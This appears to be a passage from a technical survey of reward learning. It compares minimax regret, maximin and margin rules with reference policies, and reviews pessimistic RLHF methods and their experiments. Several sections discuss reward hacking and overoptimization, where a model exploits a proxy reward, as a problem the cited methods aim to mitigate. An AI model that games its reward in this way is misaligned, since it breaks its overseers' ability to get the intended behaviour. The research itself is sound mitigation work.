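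These bounds are more useful for minimax regret than for the other rules. The minimax-regret policy's largest regret cannot exceed that of π*, so if the true reward is in W, the policy's true regret is at most G. Only the coverage bound can guarantee lower regret than copying the demonstrator with the smallest slack. Copying that demonstrator already limits regret to its slack, and the quality bound is never lower than that.

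Maximin can guarantee almost no return over this set, because the set always contains the constant reward. In a 20-by-20 grid with five actions, that reward is 1/2,000 for every state-action pair, so no policy can have a worst-case return above 0.0005 per step.

### Choosing one reward from the set

Kim and colleagues do not use any of the three rules. They select a single reward,

r̂ = the r in W that maximizes r·(d̄ − d_base),

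where d̄ is the demonstrators' average visit frequencies and d_base belongs to a baseline policy assumed to be much worse. This uses a margin, but it measures the demonstrators against a weak baseline and picks the reward that makes the margin largest. The cautious rules all prepare for an unfavourable reward, and this one gives no protection against it.

The baseline can decide the result. Suppose the baseline for the two routes is a slow road that nobody would drive. If the slow road is worth 60 under both rewards, the formula gives λ = 0.2, and an apprentice that optimizes the resulting reward takes the top route. If it is worth 60 under w1 and 0 under w2, the formula gives λ = 0.5, and the apprentice takes the bottom route.

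Kim and colleagues offer two further ways to narrow the set. A designer can require every action that no demonstrator took to be worse than the best action by at least δ, which builds in pessimism about unfamiliar behaviour. The designer can also add known performance gaps between demonstrators as constraints. If demonstrator A beats B by at least 0.2 and B beats C by at least 0.3, then the best policy must beat the worst by at least 0.5 under every remaining reward, which excludes the constant reward.

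### Portals and tool calls

The main experiment uses a 20-by-20 grid with a goal in one corner and 20 portals that act as shortcuts. In one version, the kth demonstrator knows the first k portals, so each added demonstrator is better than the last. In the other, each demonstrator knows only one portal, so adding demonstrators covers more portals without raising individual quality. Every demonstrator supplies 100 runs and has a declared slack of 0.1. The table gives the average regret of the truly optimal policy under the learned reward, over 20 random maps.

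| Demonstrators | Method | With 1 | With 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increasingly good | selected from the reward set | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| Increasingly good | maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| One portal each | selected from the reward set | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| One portal each | maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |

The third row is the most impressive, because no demonstrator there is close to optimal. But the constant reward would score a perfect zero on this measure, since every policy is optimal under it. The experiment does not show how well an apprentice trained on the learned reward would do under the true one. The reward set also remains very large. A slack of 0.1 allows every reward that gives each state-action pair at most 0.1, because every policy's regret is then at most 0.1. The results therefore support the conditions and the selection formula together, but they do not show that the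 reward set is small.

Kim and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, to score solutions to arithmetic problems. Each solution is a chain of up to five calls to tools such as "add" and "divide". Each of five demonstrators knew one tool and wrote "unknown" in place of the others. With one demonstrator, the trained model scored a correct solution above one with a single wrong tool name 63.7 percent of the time. With all five, this rose to 75.2 percent. The maximum-entropy version averaged 32.3 percent, which is worse than guessing.

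The baseline in this test wrote "unknown" for every tool, so the demonstrators' mistakes looked like the baseline's output. As a result, those mistakes largely cancelled out in the selection formula, and mainly the correct calls earned reward. Human mistakes would rarely match a baseline this closely.

### Comparisons reveal only differences

Language models more often learn from comparisons than from demonstrators with a declared slack. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people say which of two responses to a prompt they prefer, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and further training makes the language model produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a 73 percent preference for response A over response B means that A's reward is 1 higher. The preference determines only this difference, so the rewards could be 1 and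 0, or −999 and −1,000.

Without a limit on rewards, every policy's worst-case return is therefore minus infinity. Adding a lower limit does not really solve the problem, because the adversary can shift each candidate reward down until the worst response under that reward reaches the limit. The apprentice then measures each policy against the worst available response. This is the maximin joy rule from the two-route example, which the designer may not have intended.

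Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, give an example with two responses whose features are (1, 1) and (1, 0). Comparing them reveals the weight on the second feature but not the first, because their first features are equal. A cautious score for the first response subtracts an uncertainty penalty that can be arbitrarily large. If the designer first subtracts (1, 0) from both feature vectors, only the second weight matters, and the factor that multiplies the penalty is at most 1.

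Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, apply the same idea to general reward models. Their method fits a reward to the comparisons, keeps every reward whose log-likelihood is within a fixed amount of the best fit, and solves

max over π of [ min over r in W of ( return of π under r − return of π_ref under r ) ].

This is the margin rule with a reference policy π_ref in place of the demonstrator. Constants cancel as before, even if they differ between prompts, as long as both policies answer the same mix of prompts.

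As with a demonstrator, the chosen policy is at least as good as the reference if the true reward is in W. Here the policy can also be guaranteed to be strictly better, which was impossible when the apprentice kept a reward under which its demonstrator was optimal. Comparisons can rule out every reward under which the reference is optimal, for example when the reference often gives responses that people clearly reject.

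The same reasoning limits the loss against any other policy π′. The chosen policy's true margin is at least its worst-case margin, which is at least that of π′. Its shortfall from π′ is therefore at most

true margin of π′ − worst-case margin of π′,

or how much the data leave in doubt about the comparison between π′ and the reference. Zhan and colleagues turn this into a bound that shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons, as long as the data cover π′ well enough.

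Covering a good policy can take a lot of data when people compare whole sequences of actions. Zhan and colleagues construct cases where each step of a good policy is C times as common under that policy as in the data, but the whole sequence is C^H times as common, where H is its length. With C = 2 and H = 20, the ratio for the whole sequence is about a million. They prove that the amount of data needed depends, in general, on C^H rather than C.

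### Pessimistic training of language models

Zhan and colleagues' maximization is hard to carry out exactly. In *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024) replace the strict reward set with a penalty for fitting the comparisons badly, and add a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The problem then reduces to a simple training loss with two terms. The first is direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. The second comes from subtracting the reference's reward, and trains the model to imitate the reference by raising the probability of the reference's responses.

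They illustrate the effect with three responses, a, b and c, and a single comparison, in which a beat b. DPO can reach its lowest loss by never giving b, however it divides the remaining probability between a and c, which is even worse than b. With the preferred response as the reference, the extra term moves all the probability to a.

Later work keeps the subtraction but uses it in different places. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, build it into the reward model. In each round, their method samples 64 responses to a prompt, takes the one the reward model scores highest, and adjusts the model to lower that response's score relative to a reference response. A penalty keeps the model consistent with the human comparisons.

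They then trained a one-billion-parameter model to summarize posts, with and without the usual penalty on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the model has moved from the reference model. Another language model judged how often the summaries beat human-written ones.

| Reward model | KL penalty | Win rate | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | yes | 40.2% | 9.2 |
| Ordinary | no | 7.2% | 192.6 |
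| Pessimistic | yes | 36.0% | 11.6 |
| Pessimistic | no | 40.8% | 114.0 |

The pessimistic reward model made the penalty unnecessary, but the best result was only 0.6 points above ordinary training with the penalty. The gain was larger on a task of continuing film reviews in a positive tone, where it scored 98.3, compared with 91.8 for ordinary training with the penalty and 95.0 for DPO. These results suggest that a reference can help set the zero point of the reward even when the model can move far from it.

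Other methods take the worst case over an ensemble of reward models. Hahami and colleagues list this as one of three common ways to combine an ensemble, alongside the average score and the average minus a multiple of the variance. Here too, the ranking of responses can depend on each model's zero point. Suppose one model scores responses A and B at 3 and 2, and another scores them at 5 and 7. A has the higher minimum. Subtracting 5 from both of the second model's scores leaves its predictions about human choices unchanged, but gives B the higher minimum.

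*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) addresses this by assuming that, for each prompt, the responses in the data have an average reward of zero. Before taking the minimum, the method corrects each ensemble member's scores by an average over responses in the dataset, so the people or models that wrote those responses serve as the reference. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) chooses, from a list of responses, the one whose reward has the highest lower confidence bound. Unlike a bound on a difference between rewards, this bound depends on where the designer sets the reward's zero point. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) relates its training penalty to a pessimistic objective, the worst case over a confidence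 region of linear rewards.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, start from a proxy reward that is only partly correlated with the true reward. Their set contains every reward with a given mean, standard deviation and correlation with the proxy, all measured on the reference policy's behaviour. The reference policy therefore earns the same return under every reward in the set, so worst-case return and worst-case margin over the reference policy differ only by a constant and select the same policy.

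For example, suppose the reference gives four responses equally often, and the true reward has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 over them. The proxy scores two responses +1 and two −1, and its correlation with the true reward is 0.4. A policy that always gives the same high-scoring response has a worst-case margin of −0.90. A policy that gives each high-scoring response half the time has a guaranteed margin of +0.4, because the correlation keeps their average true reward from falling below 0.4, even though either one could be much worse.

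Liu, Sun and Zheng tested the method on five tasks, including one in RLHF. It achieved better worst-case returns than an earlier method that optimizes the proxy while penalizing departures from the reference. They left out trajectories containing state-action pairs that the reference never visits, and reported separately how often those pairs occurred. The set places no limit on the rewards for those pairs, so the published worst cases omit the behaviour that could be most harmful.

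### What a poor reference costs

A is better than B by 1 under the first of the two ensemble members above and worse by 2 under the second. The table shows the margin rule's results for four references, two of which are responses that no sensible policy would give.

| Reference | A's margins | B's margins | Choice | Guaranteed margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | +1, −2 | 0, 0 | B | 0 |
| A | 0, 0 | −1, +2 | A | 0 |
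| Gibberish: 10 below B under both | +11, +8 | +10, +10 | B | 10 |
| Odd response: 1 below B, then 6 below | +2, +4 | +1, +6 | A | 2 |

When the reference is gibberish, the rule's choice guarantees a margin of 10, but even the other response would have guaranteed 8. A large guaranteed margin over a weak reference is therefore little evidence of quality, as with the bad driver whom the margin apprentice easily beat. The rule still chooses the same response as it would with B as the reference, because the gibberish is equally far below B under both rewards.

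The odd response is more of a problem as the reference. It does so badly under the second reward that both A and B compare well with it there, so the rule guards against the first reward instead. The rule chooses A to avoid losing 1 relative to B if the first reward is true, but A loses 2 relative to B if the second is true. Minimax regret needs no reference and chooses A with probability 1/3, for a largest regret of 0.67.

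An unusual reference can also make harmless responses look dangerous simply because it seldom gives them. In the correlation-based set, rewards have a fixed standard deviation over the reference's responses. Ignoring the correlation condition, the reward for a response that the reference gives with probability p can be up to √((1 − p)/p) standard deviations below average. That is about 1.7 standard deviations for a response given 25 percent of the time and about 10 for one given 1 percent of the time.

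The usual advice is to pick a reference that the data cover well. Zhu and colleagues suggest the most common feature vector in the data, and Zhan and colleagues recommend the distribution that produced one side of the comparisons. Liu, Lu and colleagues use the preferred responses. This choice makes the guarantee more demanding but leaves less room for guaranteed improvement.

Minimax regret avoids this choice but, as with the unseen terrain, often selects options nobody has evaluated. If a new response's reward could be anywhere from 10 below B's to 10 above it, and B is the only alternative, minimax regret selects the new response half the time, while the margin rule with B as its reference never does.
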